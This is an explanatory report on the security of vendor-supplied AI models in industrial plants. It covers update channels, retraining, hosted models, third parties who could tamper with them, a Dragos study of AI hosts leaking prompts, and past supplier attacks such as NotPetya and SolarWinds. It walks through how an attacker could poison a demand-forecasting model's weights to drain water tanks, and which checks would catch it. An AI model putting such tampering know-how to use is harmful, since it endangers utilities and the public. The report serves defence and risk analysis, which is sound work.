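# Vendor-Supplied AI Models in Industrial Operations and the Security of Their Updates

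## What are vendor-supplied models in a plant, and how do their updates arrive?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Power companies, water utilities and factories now run AI models inside or beside their OT, mostly to spot failing machines, check product quality and advise the staff who run the equipment. A vendor-supplied model is one that an outside company trains, hosts or updates for the operator, which is the company that owns or runs the plant. The vendor may sell the model alone or as part of a device, software product or service.

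A model consists largely of weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. A model update is any change to a model in use: new weights, retraining, new settings, or a change to a hosted model whose network address stays the same. An update can therefore change how a plant runs without changing the plant's own control program.

The best available figure on adoption comes from Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries and 21 industrial sectors. Cisco, which makes network equipment, ran the survey with Sapio Research, and the published results cover companies with annual revenue above $100 million. RCR Wireless (2026) reported that 61% of these organisations had AI in live operations, but that only 20% considered their deployments mature and fully scaled. The 61% figure is probably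 too high for plants in general, because Cisco sells the networks that industrial AI needs and the sample excludes small water utilities. The figure also doesn't separate models that operators buy from models that they build themselves.

### The equipment around the model

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains OT through the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, which makes the physical change. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. Loops can also be nested,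 so that one supplies the setpoint for another.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a fixed program. A supervisory system sits above the PLCs. For equipment scattered over a region, such as pipelines, water mains and power lines, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls the remote sites every few seconds, displays their state to staff and sends new setpoints. A refinery or power station on a single site more often has a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates many local controllers. Either system may send data to a historian, a database of past measurements.

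A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the main controls do. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the other systems. Some newer products let the safety and control systems communicate, or combine them in one device from one vendor. This is convenient, but the separation also protects a plant from a bad command issued elsewhere, including one from an AI model.

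Plants change this equipment slowly. Many processes run continuously, so restarting a machine to fix a problem is usually unacceptable, and operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. According to NIST, both the vendor and the user need to test a software update thoroughly before installation, and some systems need revalidation afterwards. OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some run on operating systems that no longer receive patches. Support often comes from a single vendor, which may withdraw it if the operator installs third-party software without approval. That makes it hard for the operator to add its own checks to the vendor's product.

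### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly sort a plant's devices and networks using the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) classifies AI applications by these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guide jointly with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries.

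| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training predictive models or for identifying significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units, which do a similar job at distant sites | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS and control-room screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
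| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and the software that manages production | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, meaning that they forecast or classify from measurements. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies list potential uses along with established ones, so an entry in the table does not mean that the use is common. The level 0 entry mainly covers data for models that run elsewhere.

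The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer and somebody may act on it. The ladder is therefore an incomplete guide to danger. An assistant on the business network isn't connected to any valve, but a person who reads its answer can open one.

### Advice, setpoints and direct control

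The harm a faulty or malicious update can do depends heavily on how the plant uses the model's output. CISA and its partners distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Active systems can be divided further into models that adjust setpoints and models that drive equipment. At a waterworks, for example, a model that monitors chlorine dosing might recommend a dose, adjust the dosing setpoint, or drive the dosing pump.

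In the mildest arrangement, the model displays a recommended dose and control-room staff decide whether to use it. If an update makes the advice worse, experienced staff may well reject it. Missing advice is harder to catch, because if the new version no longer flags a failing pump, staff see nothing to question. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. In their fictional example, a model is supposed to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk they name is premature replacement, but a failure the model doesn't predict could cost much more.

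If the model instead writes the setpoint, it takes the place of an outer control loop. The PLC works as designed and brings the chlorine to whatever concentration the model sets, right or wrong. A range check in the PLC program would stop an absurd value, but not one that is within the range and wrong for the day's water.

With direct control, the model's output operates the dosing pump or changes the control logic. Problems can then grow before staff notice them, so the agencies want operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. If the model makes an error, the plant depends on fixed limits, alarms from sensors that the model does not influence, and the safety instrumented system, if there is one.

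The plant's engineers decide, through the program that handles the model's output, which of these arrangements applies. The same model file could light a warning lamp at one site and move a valve at another, and a vendor that ships one update to both sites may not know that they use the model differently.

For now, most industrial AI seems to advise people rather than control machines. In February 2026, Parsec, which sells manufacturing software, surveyed 1,200 manufacturing leaders and found that 72% had adopted AI in some capacity but only 10% had done so widely. The leading uses were quality control (50%), IT operations (46%) and supply chain management (45%). Parsec also reported that AI use remained limited in core production workflows and real-time controls. The survey covers only manufacturers, so its findings may not apply to power or water. Still, if the findings are roughly right,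 a bad model update today would more often mislead a person than directly change what a machine does.

### Updates in firmware and in files

Some OT devices now contain an AI model. CISA and its partners give the example of models that predict the frequency of a power grid. The model's weights can be part of the firmware, the software that the manufacturer installs in the device, in which case new weights arrive with new firmware. If the device has no outside connection, the operator decides when to install the update and can do it during a planned outage, like any other OT change. But some of these AI functions need the internet to work, and the vendor may be able to update a connected device on its own schedule. Either way, the operator typically sees one version number for the firmware as a whole. The operator has to rely on the vendor's release notes or its own tests to learn whether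 the weights changed and how that affected the outputs, and may never find out.

An on-site model, which the operator stores and runs on its own equipment, is easier to keep track of. *Updating the AI model*, a manual page for the TwinCAT control software from the German automation company Beckhoff, describes how to replace the model file while the machine runs. An engineer copies the new model and its description file onto the system and sets a variable in the running PLC. The control program then closes its session with the old model and loads the new one. Until loading finishes, that part of the program cannot query a model. The engineer doesn't have to recompile the program or stop TwinCAT, as long as the model's inputs and outputs keep the same order and shape.

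That proviso concerns only the form of the data. TwinCAT uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the input and output data types, and the hash stays the same as long as the types do. A new model can therefore fit the interface even if its judgements are the opposite of the old model's. If the interface changes, Beckhoff recommends revising the code and retesting the project before loading it, and loading it then involves a stop. Beckhoff lists no retest for a swap that keeps the same interface, though an operator can insist on one. The company also advises customers to fine-tune the existing model instead of changing its architecture, so that the "runtime behavior" remains the same. This presumably refers to properties such as computing time, since new weights are meant to change the outputs.

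So a model update can happen without the outage that would normally force people to plan and test. Beckhoff's *File management of the ML description files* describes one method that goes through the engineering software and restarts the TwinCAT runtime, and another that goes through the PLC program and needs no restart. Operators who want the outage can use the first method.

When a model runs on a single controller, whoever can write to that controller decides when the model changes, whether that is the operator's engineers or a contractor or vendor with remote access. Larger plants automate updates. Siemens' *AI Asset Manager* distributes models to many on-site devices, and customers can upload a model by hand or have the software download it automatically from a cloud service. A dashboard shows every deployment, and the software sends alerts when a model or its data behave unexpectedly.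 The models run locally, and Siemens packages them so that they can run offline. Customers choose whether the models come from their own staff or a supplier.

Microsoft documents the fully automated version, in which a pipeline in its Azure cloud trains, evaluates and registers a model, then sends it after approval to the Siemens model manager on site. The operator holds the file and can see where it runs, but the timing of updates is now decided by whoever sets the approval rule instead of an engineer at a machine. A single approval, even one given by an attacker, can send a model to a whole fleet of devices.

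### Retraining on the plant's own data

Predictive models lose accuracy when the plant changes and its data no longer resemble the training data, a problem known as drift. Vendors address drift by retraining models on a schedule. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers IoT SiteWise, which collects industrial data and looks for anomalies in it. In September 2025, AWS added automatic retraining at intervals from 30 days to one year (AWS, 2025).

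The customer chooses how much history each retraining uses, from 180 to 720 days, and who promotes the new model (replaces the old model with it). Under service-managed promotion, AWS evaluates the versions and activates the best performer without asking the customer. Under customer-managed promotion, the operator first reviews the scores: precision (the share of alarms that were real), recall (the share of real anomalies that the model caught) and a summary measure of how well it separates normal from abnormal readings.

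The default matters more than the options because busy people keep defaults. AWS's *Enable anomaly detection on sensors of an asset*, in the edition of the user guide for its China regions, gives the default as service-managed and lists delivery of detailed performance scores as optional. An operator who accepts both defaults decides once, when setting up the schedule. After that, the schedule determines when the model is retrained, and AWS determines which version to activate. The operator can still find out which version was trained last, but only by looking it up. AWS's *Enable anomaly detection on sensors across assets* also includes a setting for specifying the version to activate.

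Retraining at the shortest interval produces about twelve candidate models a year, or more than 120 over the ten-year life of an ordinary piece of OT equipment. Few plants could give each one the testing NIST expects for a software update. Each new version is trained on whatever the sensors recorded in the preceding months, including any readings that were wrong or that someone had tampered with.

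### Models that run somewhere else

SiteWise's anomaly detection is also a hosted model, which means it runs on the provider's computers and the plant reaches it over a network. The vendor can therefore replace or adjust the model at any time, regardless of any retraining schedule. The plant still uses the same address, sends the same kind of request and receives the same kind of answer. Unless the vendor announces the change or offers fixed versions, the operator can detect it only by noticing that the answers differ, perhaps after they have caused trouble.

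Withdrawal of a model is the one change that customers cannot overlook. Amazon Lookout for Equipment was a hosted service that analysed sensor data for signs of abnormal machine behaviour. AWS closed it to new customers on October 7, 2025, and recommended SiteWise as a replacement. Existing customers lose access to the service's console and resources after October 7, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Lookout for Equipment*. A year's notice is generous for cloud software, but a plant that expects its equipment to last 10 to 15 years must find, test and introduce another model well before the machines it monitors wear out.

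The chain is longest when the vendor's product relies on a general-purpose model from a third company. In a maintenance assistant that answers technicians' questions, for example, the vendor writes the software and supplies the manuals, while an AI company's language model generates the answers. The AI company decides when to change or retire its model. The vendor may be able to postpone the switch by staying on a fixed version, if the AI company offers one. The operator usually has no contract with the AI company and cannot see its releases, and the assistant's version number can stay the same when the underlying model changes. There is little public guidance on this arrangement. CISA and its partners tell operators to make OT vendors clarify the supply chain of the models in their products, including where those models are hosted, and to ask whether the product can work on site or without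 a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud.

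## How does buying a model change who can harm the plant?

Suppose a water company's own engineers build a model that forecasts how much water customers will use. To tamper with it, an attacker has to break into the company, win over an employee, or compromise something the engineers brought in from outside, such as a software library. If the company buys an identical model from a vendor, most of those routes remain, because the company's own network still carries the forecasts to the pumps. The attacker can also go through the vendor or anybody the vendor depends on.

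Building a model in house reduces the number of outsiders who could harm the plant, but some remain. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, and the standard installer chose it over the real one. The package collected usernames, network addresses and files from the machines it reached. Engineers building a model at a water company could have installed it as easily as engineers at a vendor.

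### What each party holds

Buying a model can give influence to six kinds of outsiders. The table lists the most influence each is likely to have, and many contracts give them less.

| Party | What it may hold | What a breach would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | Weights, training system, customers' process data, the right to release updates, sometimes a remote login to the plant | Changing the model for one customer or all of them; copying plant data; entering the plant through the login |
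| Vendor's cloud host | The machines that store and run the model, and administrator control over them | Reading data in use; altering or stopping a hosted model; swapping files that await download |
| Maker of the underlying model | The general-purpose model inside the vendor's product and, if it hosts that model, the questions that plant staff ask | Changing the answers in every product built on the model; reading the questions |
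| Data suppliers | Weather feeds, records of machine failures, other training data | Skewing forecasts or retraining without touching the vendor's systems |
| Integrator (the contractor that connects the model to the plant) | Passwords, network drawings, PLC programs, remote access | Reaching controllers directly; removing the limits on what the model's output can do |
| Governments with legal power over any of these | Power to demand data or help, or to forbid supply | Leaking data that a company handed over; a lawful order needs no breach at all |

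The right to change the model deserves the most attention, because someone who has it can carry out an attack without ever connecting to the plant, while someone who can only read plant data can plan one. According to Smith and Ingram, attackers now aim to manipulate an AI system's output as well as to gain privileges and move through a network. They might slow the system down, flood staff with false alarms or make it less accurate. Much academic research looks for small, calculated changes to a model's input that will fool it, but Smith and Ingram consider ordinary intrusion more practical for an attacker who can get access. The vendor's passwords and administrator accounts are therefore a bigger worry for an operator than calculated changes to the model's input.

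The integrator often has the most direct access to the controllers, and it may write the program that handles the model's output. It is easy to overlook because it may never touch the model. A company that builds its own model may also hire an integrator, so this risk doesn't always come from buying the model.

Governments, unlike the other parties, can act openly and within the law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Both laws make it easier to obtain plant data than to order a sabotaged update, which would be a far graver step. The operator of a dam or power grid still has reason to ask which governments could pressure its vendor and its vendor's host.

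Buying a model also changes who counts as an insider. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts threat actors by their access. External adversaries have no legitimate access, insiders can reach the data and tools used in development, intermediaries control files on their way to the user, and end users work through the finished product. The scheme comes from earlier literature on language models, not from measurements of attacks, but it fits a forecasting model well enough. When a plant buys its model, the insiders work for another company, so the operator can't vet them, supervise them or revoke their passwords when they leave.

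### The update channel as a standing way in

A vendor's update enters the plant through a channel the operator set up for it, so an attacker who tampers with the update doesn't have to break through the plant's defences from outside. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage from first delivery because updates often spread automatically and without manual review, which means a malicious one can travel through an established channel. The operator may have spent months examining the original model before buying it, but that examination covers only the version it examined. If the operator blocks updates, though, nobody corrects the model as it drifts.

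A hypothetical water company illustrates how far the effects of a bad update could spread. The company has 40 pumping stations, each of which fills a storage tank. A vendor's model forecasts the next day's hourly water demand around each tank. The company's own scheduling program uses these forecasts and electricity prices to decide when the pumps run, and PLCs start and stop the pumps. The vendor sends new weights once a month and has no connection to the PLCs.

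At one station, electricity is expensive from 6 a.m. to noon, so the schedule fills the tank overnight and leaves the pumps off all morning. Customers will use 600 cubic metres an hour, or 3,600 over the six hours. With a reserve of 500, the tank should hold 4,100 cubic metres at 6 a.m. An attacker has altered the model so that it forecasts demand of only 450 cubic metres an hour, which is 25% too low. The schedule therefore puts only 3,200 cubic metres in the tank. The level reaches the reserve at 10:30 and, if nobody intervenes, the tank is empty at 11:20.

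The tampering passes through seven places on its way to the pumps, and somebody could stop it at most of them:

1. **The vendor's training system.** The attacker uses a stolen login to alter the training data or the weights. A rule that a second person must approve every change could block this, provided the attacker doesn't control both accounts.
2. **The vendor's evaluation.** The vendor compares the new model's forecasts with past demand. An error of 25% would stand out, unless the attacker can also edit the test data or has confined the error to rare conditions, such as very hot days.
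3. **Release.** The vendor signs the file and sends it. This step offers little protection here, because the signature goes on after the tampering.
4. **Arrival at the water company.** Engineers can run the new version beside the old one for a week and compare both with metered demand. They would probably see the shortfall on the first morning.
5. **The scheduling program.** It can compare each forecast with a crude one, such as demand on the same weekday last week, and refuse a gap of more than 15%. A plain range check would fail, because 450 cubic metres an hour is an ordinary figure in winter.
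6. **The control room.** Staff may notice at 6 a.m. that the tanks are lower than usual and order more pumping.
7. **The pumping station.** A fixed rule in the PLC can start the pump when the tank falls to its reserve, whatever the schedule requires.

The company controls the last four of these. If the vendor hosts the model, the company may not be able to run the week of comparison at the fourth step, but the other three still work. The check in the scheduling program seems to give the most protection for the effort, since it takes a few lines of code and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or alertness.

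The rule in the PLC protects a single station well. If the pump delivers 500 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 600, the tank loses only 100 an hour and still holds 350 at noon. Customers notice nothing, and the company pays a higher electricity bill. But the same update went to all 40 stations, so 40 pumps start at 10:30 and together need 20,000 cubic metres an hour. If the treatment works can supply only 15,000, each station gets 375 on average, and at noon each tank holds about 160 cubic metres, a third of its reserve. Customers still have water, but a burst main or a large fire that afternoon could change that, and no tank in the region would have much to spare.

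### One breach, many plants

The 40 stations fail together because they share a model, and separate companies that share a vendor fail together for the same reason. Suppose 200 utilities each run their own model, and each faces a 1% chance every year that somebody tampers with it. On average, two utilities are affected each year. Now suppose all 200 buy from one vendor that is half as likely to be breached, and that a breach reaches every customer. The average falls to one utility a year, but all 200 are now affected at once in an average of one year out of 200, and none are affected in the other years.

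Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse simultaneous incidents are than separate ones. If each incident only costs some money, the utilities should buy from the vendor. But utilities in trouble borrow crews, pumps and water tankers from their neighbours, which they can't do when the neighbours have the same problem. The vendor's risk also rises with the number of plants it can reach, because access to 200 plants is worth far more effort to an attacker than access to one.

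Vendors can make it less likely that one breach harms many plants. They can send a new version to a few customers first and wait before sending it to the rest, which limits the damage from any fault that appears quickly. They can also keep separate credentials and release approvals for each customer. Neither measure helps much against a patient attacker who controls the release system.

### Plant data in other people's hands

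To forecast demand for 40 stations, the vendor needs flow readings, tank levels and probably the capacity of each pump. A maintenance product needs the failure history of each machine. Each record reveals little by itself, but an attacker could combine them to work out which station has no spare pump, which tank empties fastest and how large an error would look normal. Questions typed into a language-model assistant can reveal more, since technicians may paste in network drawings or passwords. An in-house model needs much the same data, but the operator can keep that data in one place it controls.

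The best recent evidence on how well AI companies protect what customers send them comes from Dragos, which sells security products for OT. Moore (2026) reported the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November, Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, and the research team sent nearly two million prompts (requests to a language model) to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, bait that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. The bait included unique web links and working keys to empty AWS accounts. Each secret went into exactly one prompt, so when somebody used it, the team could tell which prompt had been read and which model, route and privacy setting it had used.

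The team also traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model. Several hundred included a system it could not identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Many customers reach models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. A request may pass through several intermediaries, and each intermediary can see the whole prompt and answer.

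Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew about it until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, along with the couple of hundred AWS keys those requests contained. They tested some keys within hours, and the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at the same time.

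In the two other breaches, some of the stolen prompts were sent under a Zero Data Retention setting, which means the provider agrees not to routinely store prompts after processing them. The setting offers little protection against a thief who copies requests as they arrive. Dragos suspects that requests were copied this way in the largest breach, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies points out that this is Dragos's interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause.

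Other leaks involved no break-in. Sellers on an open marketplace offered cheap access to models, logged the requests and tried out the secrets they found. McDaniel (2026) noted in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt. This matters more for a plant than the thefts do, because it shows an intermediary changing what a model receives without the customer's knowledge. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including roughly two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. In one case, somebody posted the full link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, so a stored copy must have existed.

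After these findings, the router company OpenRouter announced on November 22, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautions, and the tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The Chinese AI company MiniMax replied two days later. According to anoni.net's Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of the links. The company switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

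Dragos tested general-purpose language-model services rather than industrial vendors, so the results apply most directly to products such as maintenance assistants. Three breached providers don't show how common breaches are across the industry. Dragos also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products. Still, somebody's use of a planted key is strong evidence of a breach, and the companies' responses support the overall finding. The most worrying result may be that the hosts didn't know about the breaches, since a vendor can't warn its customers about a breach it hasn't noticed.

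Operators can plant canaries, such as fake passwords, in the data they send out, as Dragos advises developers to do. If somebody uses one, the operator knows the data has leaked. An unused password is only weak evidence that the data is safe, because a thief who wants pump capacities has no reason to try it.

### The knowledge that leaves with the model

Engineers who build a demand model learn which flow meters read high, how a public holiday changes the morning peak and how large an error to expect in August. A company that buys the model receives a forecast and perhaps an accuracy score. After a few years, the staff who used to forecast by hand have retired or forgotten how. If the average error then rises from 4% to 7%, nobody at the company can tell whether the cause is the weather, a broken meter or tampering, and they would naturally ask the vendor.

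Bargaining power also tends to shift to the supplier. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, end users may lack both the contractual leverage and the technical visibility to check their AI suppliers, while suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only one part of a longer supply chain. As a result, users often trust their suppliers without verifying that the trust is justified.

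Small companies can lose this knowledge without buying anything. If one engineer built the in-house model and then takes another job, nobody left at the company understands it. Whether a company buys its model or builds it, it would keep much of the important knowledge by running a crude forecast of its own and having one employee look at it every week. The company in the example needs that forecast anyway, for the check in its scheduling program.

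### What AI does to the price of an attack

AI tools are making attacks on plants and suppliers easier. On August 19, 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs in the United States. The attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and looking for PLCs that were exposed to the internet and ran outdated software. The agencies described reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, and warned of possible disruption, safety incidents and equipment damage (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing (gHale, 2026, *Siemens PLC a Threat Target*).

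TechCentral.ie reported that Siemens replied that the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and that the attackers were using new techniques against possible misconfigurations. This suggests that AI is saving attackers labour on weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The agencies did not estimate the saving in their warning. McDaniel, who works for the security company GitGuardian, says an attacking AI agent costs a few dollars to run. He cites a case Microsoft observed in which an agent went from scanning public code to copying secrets out of a cloud store in about five minutes.

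Cheap labour for attackers changes the comparison between building and buying a model. Small utilities used to be partly protected because they were not worth an attacker's time, but they lose that protection when an attacker can try thousands of sites for very little money. This favours buying from a vendor with full-time defenders. But when a vendor's password leaks, the vendor now has hours to react, where it might once have had weeks. No choice of model helps a plant whose PLC is reachable from the internet, because an attacker can go straight to the PLC.

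### When the vendor is the safer choice

A small water utility may have one person who looks after computers, among other duties. That person can't watch login records at night, review every software library and retrain a model properly. A good vendor can afford separate people for all of this. It also sees the same model in many plants, so a fault that one customer reports can lead to a fix for everyone. An in-house model that nobody has touched for four years has no update channel for an attacker to use, but it has probably drifted, and it may run on software with well-known security flaws.

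This argument depends on the vendor being careful, and a large or specialised vendor may not be. The three breached hosts in the Dragos study were in the business of running models, and they still missed the intruders. A small utility would struggle to tell a careful vendor from a careless one before signing a contract.

Defenders of buying can also point out that most of these models seem only to advise people. If a tampered model tells staff to overheat a boiler, they may refuse, and if they don't, an independent safety instrumented system will shut the boiler down. This argument is sound for sudden damage, provided the safety system shares no network, vendor or sensor with the model. It is much weaker for slow or silent harm, because a safety system has no limit for a failing bearing that the model didn't flag or a tank that is merely lower than it should be. Some plants, including many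 pumping stations, have no safety instrumented system.

A utility should buy a model if it can't staff its own, controls when each update takes effect, and can run the pumps at all its sites on fixed rules at the same time when the forecasts are wrong. The water company in the example meets these conditions except that its treatment works can't feed all 40 pumps at once. It could fix that by raising the minimum overnight tank level, though it would lose some of its savings from cheap-rate electricity. Building in house makes more sense for a large operator that already employs people who understand both the process and the model, especially if the model writes setpoints or many neighbouring plants use the same vendor. An operator that can neither run the model itself nor run the plant without it would do better to keep the model in an advisory role until it can do one or the other.

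## What do past compromises of industrial suppliers show?

Attackers have reached industrial companies through their suppliers since at least 2013. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software, not AI models. But model updates depend on the same kinds of vendor websites, release servers and administrator passwords that attackers compromised in those cases, and on customers who trust whatever the vendor sends.

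### Havex: infected installers on vendors' websites

In 2013 and 2014 a hacking group known as Dragonfly or Energetic Bear broke into the websites of at least three European makers of industrial equipment and replaced genuine installers with ones infected with Havex, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. At the Belgian company eWON, for example, the attackers uploaded an infected installer and redirected the download links to it. Engineers downloaded the file themselves, so the attackers didn't have to break into any plant.

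Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* identifies the infected products and how long each was available:

| Vendor | Infected software | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| MESA Imaging (Switzerland) | Driver for industrial cameras that measure distance | Six weeks in June and July 2013 |
| eWON (Belgium) | eCatcher, part of its Talk2M remote maintenance service | Ten days in January 2014; 250 downloads |
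| eWON (Belgium) | eGrabIt | Unknown |
| MB Connect Line (Germany) | mbCHECK (European version), mbCONFTOOL and VCOM_LAN2 | April 16 to 23, 2014 |

Two of the three vendors sell products for remote access to plants, which is probably why the attackers chose them. eWON reported that the malware could, under restricted conditions, steal a user's Talk2M login. An attacker with that login could try to connect to a plant remotely, as a maintenance engineer does.

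Netresec gives a hash for most of the infected files but doesn't say whether any of them carried a valid signature. The number of plants affected is also unknown, because the 250 downloads cover only one product and some may never have been installed.

Inside the plant, Havex mostly gathered information. According to CISA's *ICS Focused Malware (Update A)* (2014), one of its components searched the network for servers that use OPC, a common standard for exchanging data between control systems. It recorded each server's name, vendor and version, and the names of the measurements it held. The US analysts found no function for controlling equipment, but in their tests the component intermittently crashed several common OPC products. A plant could therefore have lost data from its machines even though the attackers only wanted to gather information.

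eWON discovered the tampering on its site in January 2014 and published a report that month. The wider campaign became public in June, after the security companies Symantec and F-Secure had analysed the malware. The US government gave the vendors' names only to infrastructure owners with access to a secure portal. Netresec published its full list in October, after a well-known industrial security specialist argued that naming the vendors would reach most of the affected plants. An engineer who installed the infected camera driver in June 2013 may therefore have waited 16 months to learn of it.

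### NotPetya: an accounting program that stopped factories

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to file taxes. In 2017 attackers used its updates to spread NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The attackers had stolen an administrator's password at the vendor and used it to take control of the update server, according to Cisco Talos' *The MEDoc Connection*. They probably had the program's source code too.

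Customers received a genuine update with a backdoor added to one of its files. (In ordinary software, a backdoor is hidden code that lets an attacker in, unlike the trigger-activated kind in a model.) *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, found the backdoor in at least three updates, released on April 14, May 15 and June 22, with eleven clean updates between them. ESET suspects that a clean update on May 17 spoiled an earlier attack, because most customers had already replaced the infected version when the attackers tried to use it on May 18. A customer who examined one update carefully and then trusted the vendor could therefore easily have examined a clean one.

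The backdoor collected the registration number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine has, so the attackers could identify whose computer they were on. It sent this information to M.E.Doc's server, disguised as the program's regular check for updates. A firewall that allowed M.E.Doc to contact only its vendor would have let the traffic through.

Sources disagree about whether M.E.Doc signed its updates. A news report reposted as MalwareTips' *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread* says it did not, while CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says the attackers probably obtained the signing keys. The first account seems more likely, because the CNCF entry is brief and hedged, and Doctor Web's *M.E.Doc backdoor lets cybercriminals access computers* (2017) includes a log in which M.E.Doc launches an unsigned malicious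 program on a customer's machine. That program was not NotPetya, though, so the log doesn't settle the question.

Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. Talos found that the malware infected new organisations for only about three hours and 20 minutes on June 27. The backdoor had already been on customers' computers for five days, and the attackers decided when to use it. Sending each update to a few customers first would therefore have done little to stop the attack, although it helps against accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

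The worm then spread through company networks to sites with no connection to Ukrainian taxes. At Cadbury's chocolate factory in Claremont, Tasmania, production stopped at 9:30 p.m., and computer and touch screens around the plant went black except for a ransom demand. Managers put staff on cleaning and maintenance the next day, according to Food Processing's *At least we know Cadbury's Claremont factory is clean* (2017). The article attributed the attack to a phishing email, but Talos later traced all the initial installations to M.E.Doc. Fortune's *Cyber ‘Worm’ Attack Hits Global Corporate Earnings* (2017) reports that Cadbury's owner, Mondelez, had a 5% fall in quarterly sales, which it blamed on delays in shipping and invoicing.

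The drug maker Merck had to shut down production temporarily. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report to US regulators, put the lost sales for that year at about $260 million and the manufacturing and repair costs at $285 million after insurance. The shutdown also contributed to a shortage of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, and Merck borrowed doses from a US government stockpile for children. The factories depended on ordinary Windows computers that shared a network with an office that used M.E.Doc, so malware could stop production without being designed for industrial equipment.

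NotPetya was easy to notice because it displayed a message on the screens of the computers it infected. The backdoor that delivered it had been on customers' systems since April, but investigators found it only when they searched for the source of the outbreak.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a bad update

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Attackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that turns Orion's source code into a finished product. The security company CrowdStrike reported in January 2021 that the attackers' malware replaced one source file during the build and then restored the original. Reviewing the stored source code therefore would not have revealed the change to SolarWinds' developers.

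Customers received the backdoor in regular Orion updates starting in March 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature because the company signed each product after building it. About 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. The attackers followed up at far fewer of them. Dragos' *Responding to the SolarWinds Software Compromise in Industrial Environments* (2020) puts the number in the dozens, based on public evidence at the time.

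The best figures for the power industry come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. About a quarter of the roughly 1,500 electric utilities that shared data with NERC, or about 375, had installed the malicious SolarWinds software, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says*. A minority of these used it in their OT networks.

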